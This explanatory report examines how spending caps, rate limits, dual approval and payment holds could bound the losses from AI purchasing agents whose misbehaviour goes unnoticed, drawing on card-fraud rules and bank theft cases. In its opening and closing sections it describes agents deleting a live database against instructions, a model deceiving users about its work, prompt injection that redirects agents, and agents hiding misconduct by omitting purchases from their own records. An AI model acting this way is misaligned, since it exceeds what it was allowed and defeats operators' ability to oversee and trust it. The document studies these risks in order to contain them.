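# How far transaction limits can bound the damage done by AI agents whose misbehaviour goes undetected

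## What does a limit promise about misconduct nobody has noticed?

Transaction limits cap how much money an account, a card or a computer program can move, either in one payment or over a period. At any moment some thefts are under way that nobody has spotted, and banks and card companies rely on limits to restrict how much is lost in the meantime. Payment companies now offer the same limits for AI agents, which raises the question of how much protection a limit gives when an agent misbehaves and nobody notices.

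*Agent cards*, a help page from the business-banking firm Mercury, defines an AI agent as a program that completes tasks without a person doing each step, and gives buying office supplies, booking flights and managing advertising as typical work. Mercury issues such an agent a payment card, and the agent can retrieve the card number, expiry date and security code. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes agents for individuals, personal assistants called dots. In one example, a dot notices that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Many agents can also take actions that don't involve money, such as editing files, sending email or running commands on a company's servers.

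An agent's operator, the person or company that runs it, can fail to notice misbehaviour for different reasons. The simplest case is an error by the agent. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending ceilings for agents, cites two entries in a public incident database. In one, from July 2025, an agent deleted a live database after acknowledging an instruction not to touch it. In the other, an agent trying to clear a project's cache erased an entire drive. Errors like these are easy to notice, but an operator could miss an agent that misreads a pack size and orders twice as much paper as needed every week, because each invoice looks normal.

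Outsiders can also take over an agent. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a design for agents' wallets, lists prompt injection as one way to do this. Someone plants text in a web page or an email, and the agent treats it as an instruction. Wang assumes that an attacker who succeeds can then request payments of any amount to anyone.

Finally, an agent may have a harmful goal that its developers never intended and that training failed to remove. Such an agent has a reason to hide its misconduct from its records. Models do sometimes give false accounts of their work. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news summary, OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. This is evidence of false reporting, not of a hidden plan, but an operator who relies on the agent's own reports would be misled in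 either case.

### Lower odds or a smaller bill

Most safety work tries to make misconduct less likely. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from protection that leaves the probability unchanged but governs how much a failure costs and who pays for it. Hua told Lichtenberg (2026), in an interview for *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, that "probability is not a guarantee." Lichtenberg gives the example of an agent that is told to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars, misreads the parameters and loses the money on an unauthorised bet.

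Suppose an agent's misconduct loses a customer $10,000 once in a hundred jobs. The expected loss is $100 a job. Better training that reduces the rate to once in a thousand lowers the expected loss to $10, but a customer affected by the misconduct still loses $10,000. If the agent can never move more than $500, the worst case is $500 at either rate, and nobody has to know which rate is right.

Hua and colleagues propose escrow, collateral and insurance to compensate customers when an agent fails. These measures move the loss to an insurer or the agent's provider. A cap reduces the loss itself, so it is more relevant to how much damage an agent can do than to who should bear it.

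Not every budget is a cap in this sense. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) derives the largest number of steps an agent may take before the chance of losing control of it exceeds a chosen tolerance. The paper describes this result as conditional on its hazard model and "not a guarantee". The formula needs an estimate of the hazard at each step, and an error in that estimate can make the budget too large or too small.

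### Four controls from payments

A transaction cap is the largest amount a single transaction may move. For example, the payments company Stripe limits each purchase on the cards it issues to $10,000 by default, according to its *Issuing spending controls*. This kind of cap does not limit the number of purchases.

A velocity check fills that gap by counting or adding up the recent transactions on one card, account or agent, and blocking or flagging activity above a threshold. A check that blocks activity enforces a rate limit, which is the most an agent may spend or do in a given period. Stripe applies a limit of $500 a day to a new card if its owner has not set one.

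Dual control requires two separate parties to approve an action before it takes effect. The wallet described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) comes close to this, since the agent assembles the purchase and the user must pass a security check before any money moves. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes the user reviewing the items and the total, then approving with a face or fingerprint scan.

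Under delayed settlement, an order becomes final only after a set waiting period, during which someone can cancel it. Hua and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until somebody has verified the delivery rather than for a set time.

Operators usually combine these with a scope limit, which restricts whom an agent may pay, which tools it may use or what it may access. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives the example of a travel-booking agent whose card works only at airlines and hotels.

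Human approval of each purchase may not last. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announces plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without further approval. With fewer approvals, protection depends more on the numerical limits.

### The token bucket

Network engineers worked out the arithmetic of rate limits for data traffic, and the same arithmetic applies to money. Their standard device is the token bucket. For spending, the bucket holds at most b dollars and refills at a steady r dollars a day, with any overflow lost. Each purchase takes its price out of the bucket. If the bucket holds less than the price, the system refuses or delays the purchase.

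*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, describes a bucket that holds four data packets and refills by one every three milliseconds. A sender who has been idle can send four packets at once. After that, the sender can send one every three milliseconds, or wait twelve milliseconds and send another four. The capacity b is therefore a burst allowance, the most that can be sent at once before the refill rate limits the sender.

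The most that anyone can spend in an interval of length t follows directly. At the start of the interval the bucket holds at most b. During the interval at most rt flows in. Every dollar spent comes out of one or the other, so

spending in any interval of length t ≤ b + rt.

Wroclawski (1997), in *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service*, wrote this rule into an internet standard and required it to hold over all time periods. That requirement makes the rule useful against an adversary, who can start at the worst possible moment and still get no more than b + rt.

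Spark, a project that moves capital between cryptocurrency markets, already applies a token bucket to money. Its code stores a maximum amount and a refill rate per second. The sum available at any moment is what was left at the last update plus the refill since then, up to the maximum. Spark's designers assume that an attacker may take complete control of the account that gives the orders, and they rely on the rate limits and an emergency freeze to "bound the damage" if that happens. The freeze is essential because, until somebody uses it, the bucket keeps refilling.

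### From the bucket to a bound on losses

Call the detection delay D: the time from the first harmful action to the moment someone recognises it and stops the agent. In the worst case every dollar the agent spends during that time is misspent, so one agent can cost at most b + rD. With N agents under identical limits the figure is N times as large; the textbook chapter gives the same result for N streams of traffic, and notes that the full combined burst occurs only if all the individual bursts coincide. Subtract R, whatever the operator can recover through refunds or cancelled orders, and the loss L satisfies

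L ≤ N × (b + r × D) − R.

This bound does not depend on the agent's motives or the probability of misconduct, so it covers error, manipulation and a harmful goal alike. For a worst-case figure, R can include only money that is certain to be recovered, and that amount is often zero.

Stopping an agent is also more complicated than the definition of D suggests. In Wang's design, the owner can freeze an agent at any time, but a freeze does not cancel payments the agent has already signed or spending allowances it has granted to others. Money can therefore keep leaving after the agent has stopped, unless the limit counts each allowance in full on the day the agent grants it.

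Suppose a purchasing agent that orders office supplies can spend up to $200 per transaction and $1,000 per day. If it starts to misspend and the company finds out after 60 days, it can misspend about $60,000. The transaction cap does not change that total; it only means the agent needs at least 300 purchases to reach it.

The "about" comes from what counts as a day. Many card limits reset at a fixed hour: Stripe's date-based periods begin at midnight UTC, and a user of such a card can spend one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. *Rate Limiting Patterns*, a guide for programmers, has the same flaw in miniature, with 200 requests passing in two seconds under a limit of 100 a minute. A rolling limit, which adds up the previous 24 hours at every purchase, closes the gap. These are the most the purchasing agent could spend under each version of "$1,000 a day":

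| How the system counts | In two minutes | In 24 hours | In 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling 24 hours | $1,000 | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| Token bucket holding $1,000, refilling $1,000 a day | about $1,000 | $2,000 | $61,000 |
| Calendar day, reset at midnight | $2,000 | $2,000 | $61,000 |

If the theft is quick, the choice of method can double the amount stolen. Over two months the method hardly matters, and the amount depends almost entirely on the product of r and D. Stripe's pages differ on which method applies, and its guide for agents refers to a "rolling period".

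The two factors are not independent, though. An agent that wasted its whole allowance every day would leave the office without paper, and somebody would complain within the week. One that diverted $50 a day among honest orders might go on for years, taking $60,000 over 1,200 days. This is slow misconduct, harm spread over many small actions that each look ordinary, and the daily limit never binds on it. Over those 1,200 days the inequality permits a loss of $1.2 million, twenty times what the agent took, so the bound is true but of little practical use.

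### Rate bounds and total bounds

A rate limit by itself provides a rate bound, which limits how much can be lost per unit of time. The purchasing agent can lose the company about $60,000 in 60 days and $365,000 in a year, and the possible loss keeps growing for as long as the misconduct goes undetected. A total bound limits the whole loss, however long the misconduct lasts.

Ordinary card products offer both fixed totals and limits that reset. Emburse's company card service lets an administrator choose between a fixed budget that the card can never exceed and a daily amount that resets at midnight, according to its help page, *Spending Restrictions*. Stripe's programming library has settings for daily, weekly, monthly and all-time limits. With an all-time limit of $10,000, the purchasing agent can never misspend more than $10,000, even if nobody ever finds out.

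Honest work also stops once spending reaches $10,000, and a person then has to decide whether to renew the budget. If that person tops up the card without checking the purchases, the cap works like a rate limit that allows larger amounts at a time. A lifetime budget avoids this because an agent that has used up the sum has no authority to act until someone has reconciled its past actions.

A bound on the rate of damage also bounds the total if D cannot exceed some known number of days. A monthly audit that was certain to catch the misconduct would set such a maximum. But no one can be certain in advance that an audit will catch an agent that works to stay hidden, so the evidence has to come from measured detection delays.

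### Conditions for the inequality to hold

A limit works only if every payment passes through it, and Wang states that the guarantee is void if a compromised agent can reach the signing function directly. Even when every payment does pass through, spending can exceed the limit, because Stripe's running total may lag behind actual spending by up to 30 seconds, and tips or fees that arrive later can push a card over its limit. A program that makes many purchases within those 30 seconds might overspend, so Wang's design checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step. *Token Budgets* (2026) also reserves money in advance, to cap what an agent spends on calls to an AI model, but its proof assumes that the model's provider reports usage correctly and keeps its prices steady during the session.

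A limit's enforcement can be faulty without any visible sign. *Bounded Loops* reports that its own spending ceiling had such a fault even though everything an operator could inspect was correct. The only question that would have exposed it was "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?"

The inequality also assumes that each dollar spent causes at most a dollar of loss. A leveraged trade can lose more than the sum put into it, and deleting a live database involves no purchase. For harms that involve no spending, an operator can limit the number of actions, and the total harm is then at most that number multiplied by the most harm one action can do. If a single action can do unlimited harm, limiting the number of actions gives no bound.

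N also has to be known. An agent can raise N if it can create further agents, each with a fresh allowance. Wang's design charges a sub-agent's spending to its parent's budget, so a parent and all its sub-agents share one limit. However, it checks each agent individually and leaves detecting collusion between separate agents to another system.

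## How do caps and velocity checks limit payment fraud?

A stolen card keeps working until its owner reports it, and some payment terminals cannot contact the bank to check the card. The rules for those terminals combine a transaction cap, a random check and a velocity check.

### Offline payments with a chip card

EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3* (2022), part of the international standard for chip cards, sets out the rules. A terminal can approve a payment offline, using only information in the chip and its own memory, or go online and ask the issuer, the bank that provided the card. Offline approval is riskier because the terminal cannot check whether the owner has just reported the card stolen. EMVCo therefore wants cards to go online periodically to protect against "threats that might be undetectable in an offline ...".

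The floor limit is the amount at which the terminal flags a purchase as too large for routine offline approval. A thief could get round it by splitting one purchase into two, so the terminal may also keep a log and add the card's most recent purchase to the current one. Because it adds only that one earlier purchase, two purchases of £30 trigger a £50 floor limit, but three of £20 do not. The log covers only one terminal, so the thief can also start again in another shop.

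Purchases below the floor limit face a random check. The payment system sets a basic percentage, a higher maximum percentage and a threshold amount. For each purchase the terminal draws a whole number from 1 to 99, and it selects the purchase for online checking if the number is no higher than a target. Below the threshold, the target is the basic percentage. Between the threshold and the floor limit it rises in a straight line:

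target = basic + (maximum − basic) × (amount − threshold) / (floor limit − threshold).

Suppose the floor limit is £50, the threshold £20, the basic percentage 10 and the maximum 70. A purchase of £35 lies halfway between the threshold and the floor limit, so its target is 10 + 60 × 15/30 = 40. Forty of the 99 possible numbers lead to an online check, a chance of about 40%. For a thief who repeats the same purchase until the terminal goes online, the results are:

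| Size of each purchase | Chance of an online check | Average total spent before the first check |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 10% | £89 |
| £20 | 10% | £178 |
| £35 | 40% | £52 |
| £49 | 69% | £22 |

The rising percentage removes the advantage of buying just under the floor limit. In this example the thief does best at £20, where the percentage starts to climb. Random selection lowers the expected loss, which is £178 here, but sets no maximum. About 12% of thieves could make 20 purchases of £20, worth £400 in all, without an online check.

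A velocity check can limit the total a thief spends offline with a stolen card. The card's chip counts every transaction and stores the count at the last online one, so the difference gives the number of consecutive offline payments. The issuer sets a lower and an upper limit on this number. Past the lower limit, the terminal should go online. If it has no connection, it may keep approving payments up to the upper limit, after which the issuer can have it refuse them. Because the count is stored in the chip, these limits apply even if the thief moves between shops. With an upper limit of five payments and a floor limit of £50, a thief can spend just under £250 offline.

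Unlike the allowance under a daily limit, that £250 does not grow with time, because the count restarts only after a successful online transaction. But an online transaction may well succeed if the owner has not noticed the theft. The issuer sees an ordinary purchase on a card that nobody has reported and approves it, which gives the thief another five offline payments. A limit that renews after a check therefore bounds the total loss only if the check catches the thief.

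These checks only set flags, and separate codes determine whether a flagged payment is sent online, declined or approved offline. The issuer stores one set of codes on the card, and the shop's bank can store another in the terminal. EMVCo strongly recommends including some codes in the terminal, because a forger could otherwise make a card whose own codes allow every payment offline. The velocity check has a similar weakness, because the terminal skips it if either limit is missing from the card. If the counters are unreadable, however, the terminal treats both limits as exceeded.

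### Contactless payments without a PIN

UK law normally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments. The customer must provide at least two of three things: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a card; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Tapping a card proves only that the person has it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, therefore exempted taps, within limits. Under the rule given in the FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), which applied until March 2026, a bank could skip the PIN for a tap of up to £100 if the taps since the last authentication totalled no more than £300 or numbered no more than five.

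The most a thief can take depends on which limit the bank applies. If the bank applies the £300 total, a thief can take £300 in three taps of £100. If it counts taps instead, the thief can make five, taking £500. A bank that applies both limits caps the loss at £300. These figures assume the owner entered the PIN just before the theft; otherwise the owner's own taps have already used part of the allowance.

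The EU, where the UK rule originated, has kept lower limits of €50 a tap and either €150 in total or five taps. The worst case there is a loss of €150 or €250, depending on which of the two cumulative limits applies. Canada and the United States have no legal cap, and the payment industry sets its own, currently C$250 in Canada.

A PIN stops a thief more reliably than an online check. A thief who does not know the PIN cannot renew the allowance, even if the owner never notices that the card is missing. The rule therefore comes close to capping the total a thief can spend by tapping in shops. It does not cover ticket gates and parking machines, which have their own exemption, or websites, where a thief can type in the card number.

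The bound is also weaker when an honest person and a dishonest one share a card. A lodger who borrows a card from the kitchen table and puts it back can spend up to £300 between the owner's PIN entries, and each PIN entry resets the allowance. An AI agent that misspends part of its budget is more like this lodger than a thief who keeps the card. If its operator approves an honest purchase and the approval renews the agent's allowance, the agent can misuse the new allowance too.

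### Exemptions that depend on measured fraud

Online shops cannot ask for a card and PIN, so customers often authenticate a payment with a code sent to their phone. EU and UK rules let a payment firm skip this step for larger payments if its fraud rate is low enough. Under the EU's technical standards, a firm can exempt card payments up to €100 if fraud makes up no more than 0.13% of the value it handles, up to €250 at 0.06%, and up to €500 at 0.01%. The firm must also analyse each payment for signs of risk, such as unusual spending. Under the UK version, a firm whose fraud exceeds the permitted rate must tell the FCA and stop using the exemption until the rate has come down.

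Multiplying each maximum by its fraud rate gives an average loss of 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment. The average stays at 15 cents or below while the most a criminal can take in one payment rises fivefold. This approach suits a firm that handles millions of payments, because its losses will be close to the average, but it is much less useful to somebody who wants to know the worst possible loss on one account.

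The rule also depends on measured fraud, which includes only the fraud that someone has recognised. Cardholders are good at recognising it because they see their statements and get their money back if they report a payment they did not make. Without people checking payments in this way, a firm could have a low measured rate because it is bad at finding fraud, and it would then qualify for a larger exemption. An operator who raised an agent's limits after a year without incidents could likewise be mistaking poor detection for good behaviour.

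### What the UK figures show

The FCA's *CP25/24* (2025), the consultation paper on lifting the cap, puts contactless fraud at about 1.3p per £100 of contactless spending, compared with 6p for unauthorised card fraud as a whole. The cap can't be credited with the whole difference, because contactless fraud might be rarer even without it. Contactless fraud usually requires stealing a physical card, whereas a criminal can buy thousands of card numbers without leaving home. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), published by the banks' trade association, puts card fraud at £594.9 million in 2025, of which £423.5 million came from remote purchases with stolen card details.

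Contactless cards started in 2007 with a limit of £10 per payment, according to Computer Weekly's *UK contactless card payment limits could be unlimited*. The limit rose from £30 to £45 in 2020 and to £100 in 2021, so the maximum value of five taps rose from £150 to £225 and then to £500. Fraudulent contactless spending reached £41.5 million in 2023, 19% more than the year before, although UK Finance found that contactless spending was growing much faster than the fraud.

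UK Finance also publishes a longer series for all fraud on lost and stolen cards. This includes cash withdrawals and purchases with a PIN, so only part of it is contactless. The average in the last column is the losses divided by the number of cases.

| Year | Contactless cap | Losses | Cases | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £30 | £94.8m | 460,142 | £206 |
| 2020 | £30, then £45 | £78.9m | 321,994 | £245 |
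| 2021 | £45, then £100 | £77.2m | 325,501 | £237 |
| 2022 | £100 | £100.2m | 401,340 | £250 |
| 2023 | £100 | £104.0m | 397,549 | £262 |
| 2024 | £100 | £111.7m | 441,582 | £253 |
| 2025 | £100 | £109.8m | 449,189 | £244 |

Losses fell in 2020, just as the cap went up by half, then rose by 30% in 2022, the first full year at £100. The pandemic makes it hard to tell how much the cap affected either change, because people who stay at home have fewer cards stolen, and shops, pubs and trains filled up again in 2022. Most of that year's increase came from a larger number of cases, and the average loss per case rose by only about 5%. The higher cap could have added more to losses than that 5%, because a higher cap can also make cards more worth stealing and so increase the number of cases. UK Finance members raised this possibility when they advised the FCA against a further increase.

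UK banks generally follow a limit agreed across the industry, so there was also no large group of customers who stayed at £45 while everyone else moved to £100, and banks were improving their fraud detection over the same years. The fraud rate per £100 is also hard to interpret because a higher cap changes both the amount stolen and the amount spent. A £70 supermarket shop that once needed a PIN now counts as contactless spending, which lowers the contactless fraud rate even if thieves take as much as before.

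Phone wallets such as Apple Pay offer a closer test of caps, since they have no standard cap. Industry data in the FCA consultation show more fraud through wallets than through contactless cards, and most in-person card fraud by value involves payments above £100. The cap itself explains some of this, because a thief cannot take £150 in one tap from a capped card. But the methods of theft also differ. Criminals trick people into revealing one-time passcodes and use them to load the victim's card onto their own phone, so wallet fraud can start without anyone stealing a physical card.

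The UK Finance figures suggest that criminals hit more cards when each card yields less. In remote purchases, the average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, which UK Finance attributes partly to extra authentication. Over the same period, the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses barely moved, from £432.3 million to £423.5 million. In the inequality for L, the loss on each card fell and N rose to make up for it. Passcodes are not caps, so this is indirect evidence about limits, but criminals facing a lower cap could adapt in the same way. The controls still had some effect, since people spent much more on cards in 2025 than in 2016 and card fraud as a whole fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent.

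This pattern did not hold in the first half of 2026. Cases of unauthorised fraud fell by 17% and losses by 2%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses from fraud in which criminals persuade the account holder to send the money rose by 22%, to £316 million. A limit that resets when the account holder enters a PIN offers little protection against this kind of fraud, because the account holder is the one making the payment.

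### Lifting the UK cap

On 19 March 2026 the FCA removed the fixed limits, which made the cap and the velocity check optional. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) explains that the new rule lets a bank skip authentication for any tap it identifies as low-risk. The bank must still monitor transactions for fraud. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the accompanying guidance lets banks judge risk from a customer's usual spending and location, the size of the payment, and the running total or number of taps since the last authentication.

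The FCA had several reasons. The government had asked regulators to help the economy grow, prices had risen since 2021, and banks had better tools for spotting fraud. The strongest argument is that banks have an incentive to set limits carefully, because they must normally refund customers for unauthorised payments and so lose money if they set a limit too high.

Of the members of the public who responded to the consultation, 84% were opposed. In response to the earlier engagement paper, 56% of industry respondents also preferred to leave the limits alone, while 20% wanted to amend them. UK Finance expected little economic benefit from a higher cap, which is understandable given that 82% of contactless payments are below £25 and more than 90% are below £50.

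The FCA's consultation paper estimated that fraud could increase by up to £31.3 million a year over three years if every bank raised its limits to £150 a tap and £450 in total, and if banks and criminals reacted as they had in 2021. The FCA describes this as a 131% increase on the current contactless fraud rate, though it is about three-quarters of the £41.5 million lost in 2023. Both figures exceed the 50% rise in the limits, so bigger losses per stolen card cannot explain the whole increase. The estimate assumes that whatever happened after 2021 would happen again, including any changes unrelated to the cap.

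The FCA calls this a worst case and thinks it highly unlikely. The inequality gives a different worst case, which is the most a thief can take from one card multiplied by the number of cards. The UK had 149 million contactless cards at the end of 2023. At £300 each, that comes to £44.7 billion, more than a thousand times the actual contactless fraud that year. The cap reliably limits the loss on one card, but the national total depends on how many cards thieves steal, which the cap does not directly control.

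Banks have changed very little so far. The FCA expected most of them to keep their limits for the foreseeable future, and UK Finance told customers that most of them would see no immediate change. Many shop terminals also decline taps above £100, and someone would have to pay to reprogram them. *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics*, the credit-scoring company FICO's commentary on the 2026 fraud report, still refers to £100 as the current limit. The 2026 fraud figures therefore don't show how much fraud would occur without a cap. If banks start to choose different limits, researchers will be able to compare customers under different caps in the same year.

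Most of the major high street banks also let customers set lower limits for themselves, but fewer than 1% of the customers who have this option use it, according to industry feedback to the FCA. In practice, the default limit therefore applies to nearly everybody. The same may well be true of the default limits on cards for AI agents.

### Brazil's cap on Pix transfers

Banks can tolerate a flexible cap because card fraud consists of millions of small, mostly unrelated losses. By contrast, a single theft in Brazil at the end of June 2025 took more than R$500 million from one financial institution alone, BMP. Many smaller institutions connect to Pix, the Central Bank of Brazil's instant payment system, through a technology supplier. Criminals got into the systems of one supplier, C&M Software, and sent transfers in the names of its clients, which included BMP. Police in São Paulo said that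 an employee had sold the criminals access. Limits on individual customers' accounts did not help, because the money came from reserves that the institutions themselves held at the central bank.

A second large theft, through a supplier called Sinqia, followed in late August. On 5 September the central bank capped each transfer through Pix or TED, an older transfer system, at R$15,000 (about $2,800). The cap applied to institutions that connected through outside suppliers and to payment institutions that the central bank had not yet licensed. An institution could have the cap lifted once it and its supplier met new security requirements.

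The cap does not limit the number of transfers, so a thief could still take R$500 million with a little over 33,000 of them. A program could send that many in a night, and Pix completes each one within seconds. The cap still helps, since 33,000 unusual transfers are easier to notice than a few hundred large ones, and someone may stop them partway through. How much money it saves depends on how quickly someone reacts. To fix the maximum loss in advance, the central bank would also need to limit each institution's hourly or daily total, using a system the supplier cannot access.

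## What do dual control and delayed settlement add?

A cap like Brazil's limits the size of a payment whether or not anyone suspects it, but dual control and delayed settlement work only if somebody recognises a wrong payment before the money becomes unrecoverable.

### How dual control works

Suppose a company pays its suppliers by bank transfer. A clerk enters the supplier's account number and the amount, and the system stores the payment order without sending it. A manager logs in separately, compares the order with the invoice, and approves or rejects it. Any later edit to the order cancels the approval, so the manager has to review it again. The clerk's login can't approve an order and the manager's can't create one, so neither of them can move money alone.

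Dual control makes a bad payment less likely to go through, but it doesn't change the burst allowance or the daily rate in the inequality for L. In the worst case, the manager approves everything and the company can still lose as much as the rate limit permits.

How much dual control helps depends on whether the approver is independent, informed and not overloaded. A manager who is colluding with the clerk will approve anything. An honest manager who sees only the invoice can't tell that the goods never arrived, and one with 300 orders to approve in a morning may not read them.

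### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 hackers used the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to order payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Das and Spicer of Reuters reconstructed the theft. The hackers asked for 35 payments worth $951 million. The New York Fed made five of them, worth $101 million, and held back the other 30. The $20 million sent to Sri Lanka came back after the receiving bank stopped the payment, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines and then went into casinos. Most of that was still missing in 2018, according to a US Department of Justice criminal complaint.

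The orders travelled over Swift, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. In May 2016, Swift (2016) warned its customers about this theft and a similar attack on another bank. In both cases the attackers had stolen credentials with the authority to "create, approve and submit" messages. Whether the thieves stole one login with all of those powers or several logins, one group could both create and approve a payment. Software enforces a two-person rule by requiring two logins, so one person who holds both can satisfy it.

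The New York Fed was in a better position to act as a second approver because it was a separate organisation and the hackers did not control its computers. But its staff mainly checked an order's format and authentication, and whether it broke US sanctions. About ten people processed the requests and might review hundreds by hand in a day. They rejected the hackers' first 35 orders because the names of intermediary banks were missing. The hackers added the names and resent the orders, and five went through automatically.

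Simple checks against Bangladesh Bank's past orders would have caught all 35. The bank had sent 285 orders in the eight months to January, fewer than two per working day, and none had gone to an individual, whereas most of the 35 did. The New York Fed looked for unusual patterns, but usually on the day after a request.

Banks stopped much of the rest by luck. The Philippine accounts were at a branch in Jupiter Street, Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions, so staff examined the orders more closely. The Sri Lankan payment failed because the hackers misspelled "foundation" as "fundation", according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*. Deutsche Bank, which was forwarding the money, and the receiving bank both queried the payment.

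An independent approver gains little by asking for confirmation through a channel that the thief controls. New York Fed staff had their own doubts about the orders, and by the evening of Thursday, the day of the orders, they had queried 12 of them with Bangladesh Bank. But they asked through Swift, and the hackers had disabled the printer for incoming Swift messages in Dhaka. It was the weekend there, and the official on duty assumed the printer was faulty.

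### Citibank's mistaken payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million of interest to companies that had lent money to Revlon, the cosmetics firm. It sent them about $894 million of its own money instead, according to Midpage's summary of the court case, *In re Citibank August 11* (2022). To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as a repayment of the whole loan and direct the principal to an internal account. A data-entry error sent the principal to the lenders.

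The trial court found in 2021 that one person entered the payment, another checked it, and a senior manager gave final approval. All three wrongly believed that filling in one field would keep the principal inside the bank, when the software's manual required three fields. The software warned them that money was about to leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount.

Extra approvers help much less when they share a mistaken belief. Suppose each of three people misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss an error only once in a thousand times. Now suppose that 5% of errors come from a misunderstanding that all three share. They miss every one of those, so the share that gets through is

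0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%.

A hundred approvers with the same misunderstanding would still let 5% through. Citibank would probably have gained more from a screen that showed the $894 million it was about to send beside the $7.8 million it expected to pay.

Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but others refused, and the trial judge ruled that they could keep what they had received. An appeals court sided with the bank in September 2022, as Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports. The bank settled with the last ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). A two-day hold would have let Citibank cancel the payment and avoid more than two years of litigation.

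### Delayed settlement as a race

Under delayed settlement, a bad payment costs money only if the hold ends before someone recognises the problem and cancels the order. Call the length of the hold h and the average time to detection m. The simplest model assumes that detection times are exponential, meaning that the chance of discovery on any given day is the same however long the payment has gone unnoticed. The share of bad payments caught in time is then

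1 − e^(−h/m).

| Average time to detection | Caught by a 3-day hold | Caught by a 30-day hold | Hold needed to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | almost 100% | 3 days |
| 7 days | 35% | 99% | 21 days |
| 30 days | 10% | 63% | 90 days |
| 60 days | 5% | 39% | 180 days |
| 1 year | 1% | 8% | 3 years |

To catch 95% of bad payments, a hold must last about three times as long as detection takes on average. Holds therefore work well against fraud that victims soon notice, but do little against misconduct that takes a long time to detect.

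A steady series of bad payments gives a similar result. When somebody finally notices, the company can cancel every payment still waiting, which means those ordered in the last h days. If the detection delay D is longer than h, the bound becomes

L ≤ N × (b + r × (D − h)).

If D is shorter than h, the company loses nothing. Under a three-day hold, the purchasing agent that misspends $1,000 a day for 60 days would take about $57,000 instead of $60,000. The $3,000 saved can count towards R even in a worst-case calculation, because the company needs nobody's consent to cancel a pending order. But the loss grows by $1,000 for each day that the misconduct goes unnoticed after that, so a hold doesn't turn a rate bound into a total bound.

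Real companies detect problems less evenly over time than the exponential model assumes, because people find problems when they look for them. Suppose an accountant checks the agent's purchases on the last day of each month. With a three-day hold, the accountant can stop only purchases from the last three days, and an agent that knows the schedule can behave well on those days. With a 31-day hold, the accountant can stop every purchase they recognise as wrong. A hold that lasts until the next review therefore protects the company much more than one that ends just before it.

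The hold must also last long enough for a warning to reach someone who can stop the payment. Staff in Dhaka discovered the theft on Saturday, about 40 hours after the first order had reached New York. They emailed, faxed and called several times, but the New York Fed monitored those contacts only on weekdays. Its staff would have seen the request to stop the payments on Monday at 7:30 a.m. A three-day hold on Thursday's orders would have run out on Sunday, after the victim knew about the theft but before anyone in New York did. A hold of three business days would still have been in force on Monday morning. The New York Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for its account holders.

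Attackers can also lengthen the time to detection. At the other bank in Swift's warning, they replaced the program staff used to read payment confirmations with one that removed the fraudulent transfers from the reports. An AI agent that keeps its own purchase records could omit purchases without malware. A company that relies on a hold therefore needs a record of pending payments that the agent cannot edit.

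### Payment holds in Britain and Singapore

UK banks use holds mainly against scams in which criminals persuade customers to send money themselves. Banks used to have to process or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, they have had up to 72 hours more to investigate suspicious payments, a change announced in the UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*. *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (Evans and Patel, 2024) explains that a bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty before it can use this extra time. It cannot delay a payment that looks ordinary, so slow misconduct would rarely trigger a hold.

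Waiting three days may not help by itself in these cases, because a customer who believes they are sending money to a romantic partner could go on believing it for months. But the hold gives the bank time to contact the customer and explain why the payment looks like a scam. If the customer insists that the payment is genuine, the bank may still release it.

Guidelines from Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority, set a 12-hour cooling-off period after a customer activates a new digital security token, the part of a banking app that approves transactions. During that time, nobody can use the token to add a payee or raise a transfer limit. The bank also alerts the customer at once. If a thief has set up the token on their own phone, the customer has 12 hours to notice the alert and call the bank.

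Singapore's banks must also block or hold certain transfers that quickly drain an account. The rule covers accounts with at least S$50,000 and applies when more than half the balance leaves within 24 hours. A patient thief could get round it by taking 40% of a S$100,000 account on the first day and 40% of the remainder on the second. That would leave S$36,000, and the rule would no longer cover the account.

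It is hard to tell how much money payment holds have saved. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* estimates that UK losses from these scams are £73 million a year lower, with nearly 35,000 fewer cases, but credits the fall to a rule that makes payment firms reimburse victims. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), the study behind those figures, assesses that rule and the publication of firms' fraud data, but not the power to delay payments.

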